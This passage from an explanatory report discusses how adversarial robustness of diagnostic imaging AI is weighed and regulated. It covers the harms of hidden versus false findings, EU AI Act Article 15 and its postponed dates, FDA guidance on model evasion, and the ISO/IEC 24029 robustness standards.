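where π is the share of patients with the disease, S_D and S_N are the rates at which the fault hides and creates findings, and w_D and w_N are the average harms of the two errors. With π = 0.005 and equal rates, the false findings do more harm in total unless one hidden case is at least 199 times as harmful as one false alarm. For an aggressive cancer it may well be, but for a slow and treatable condition it may not.

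Follow-up offers even less protection against fraud, because in the billing schemes that Finlayson and colleagues described, the doctor who would normally correct a false finding may be the one who wants it. Ignoring normal-to-disease errors would leave out the attack with the clearest financial motive, so testers should publish both curves and let each hospital weight them for its own patients.

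### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for robustness. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It also names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires providers to take measures to prevent, detect and control them where appropriate.

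Article 15 of the EU AI Act instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no attack budget, required measure of susceptibility or pass mark. Under Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory text and reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the appropriate level of robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A developer would struggle to identify that state of the art for one-pixel attacks on diagnostic images, because researchers don't agree on how to calculate a success rate.

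The recital also states that the instructions for use should declare the expected level of performance metrics. A manufacturer could meet this by publishing its curves for hidden and false findings, along with the attack budget and search effort, or by publishing a single accuracy figure. These provisions would not make two manufacturers' figures comparable.

The duties do not yet apply to medical devices because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, manufacturers gained 12 months, until 2 August 2028, if their AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the same date for high-risk products under Annex I, the list that includes medical devices,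 and 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if no robustness standard is ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using a classifier bought in 2027 that never had to meet Article 15.

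What the duty requires may also change for medical devices. Mondaq describes a provision that limits specific requirements of the AI Act where the EU's medical device rules already give equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the primary framework. Until these questions are settled, manufacturers cannot be sure which parts of Article 15 they will have to satisfy.

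### US guidance and ISO/IEC 24029

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the subject through guidance, which recommends practices but does not bind manufacturers as a statute does. Its 2023 guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices recommends modelling possible threats, assessing the risks and testing the product's security. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software lists "model evasion", the deliberate alteration of inputs to cause a wrong classification, among the threats to consider.

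That draft does not prescribe a pixel count, a norm limit or a maximum success rate, so a manufacturer could respond with a one-pixel test, a dense attack or an argument that nobody can reach the model input. This flexibility makes sense for an agency that reviews devices ranging from heart monitors to mammography software, but it means each manufacturer must propose its own test and justify the result.

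The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, including proofs like those few-pixel verifiers attempt. To apply Part 2, a developer first has to define the property to prove and the range of inputs over which it should hold.

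For a mammogram, that means deciding how many pixels may change, where and by how much. The series is a general methodology for neural networks, not a clinical standard, and it sets no such limits for diagnostic images. Two developers could both follow the method correctly, with one proving robustness to a single faint pixel in the margin of the image and the other to ten bright pixels in the breast.
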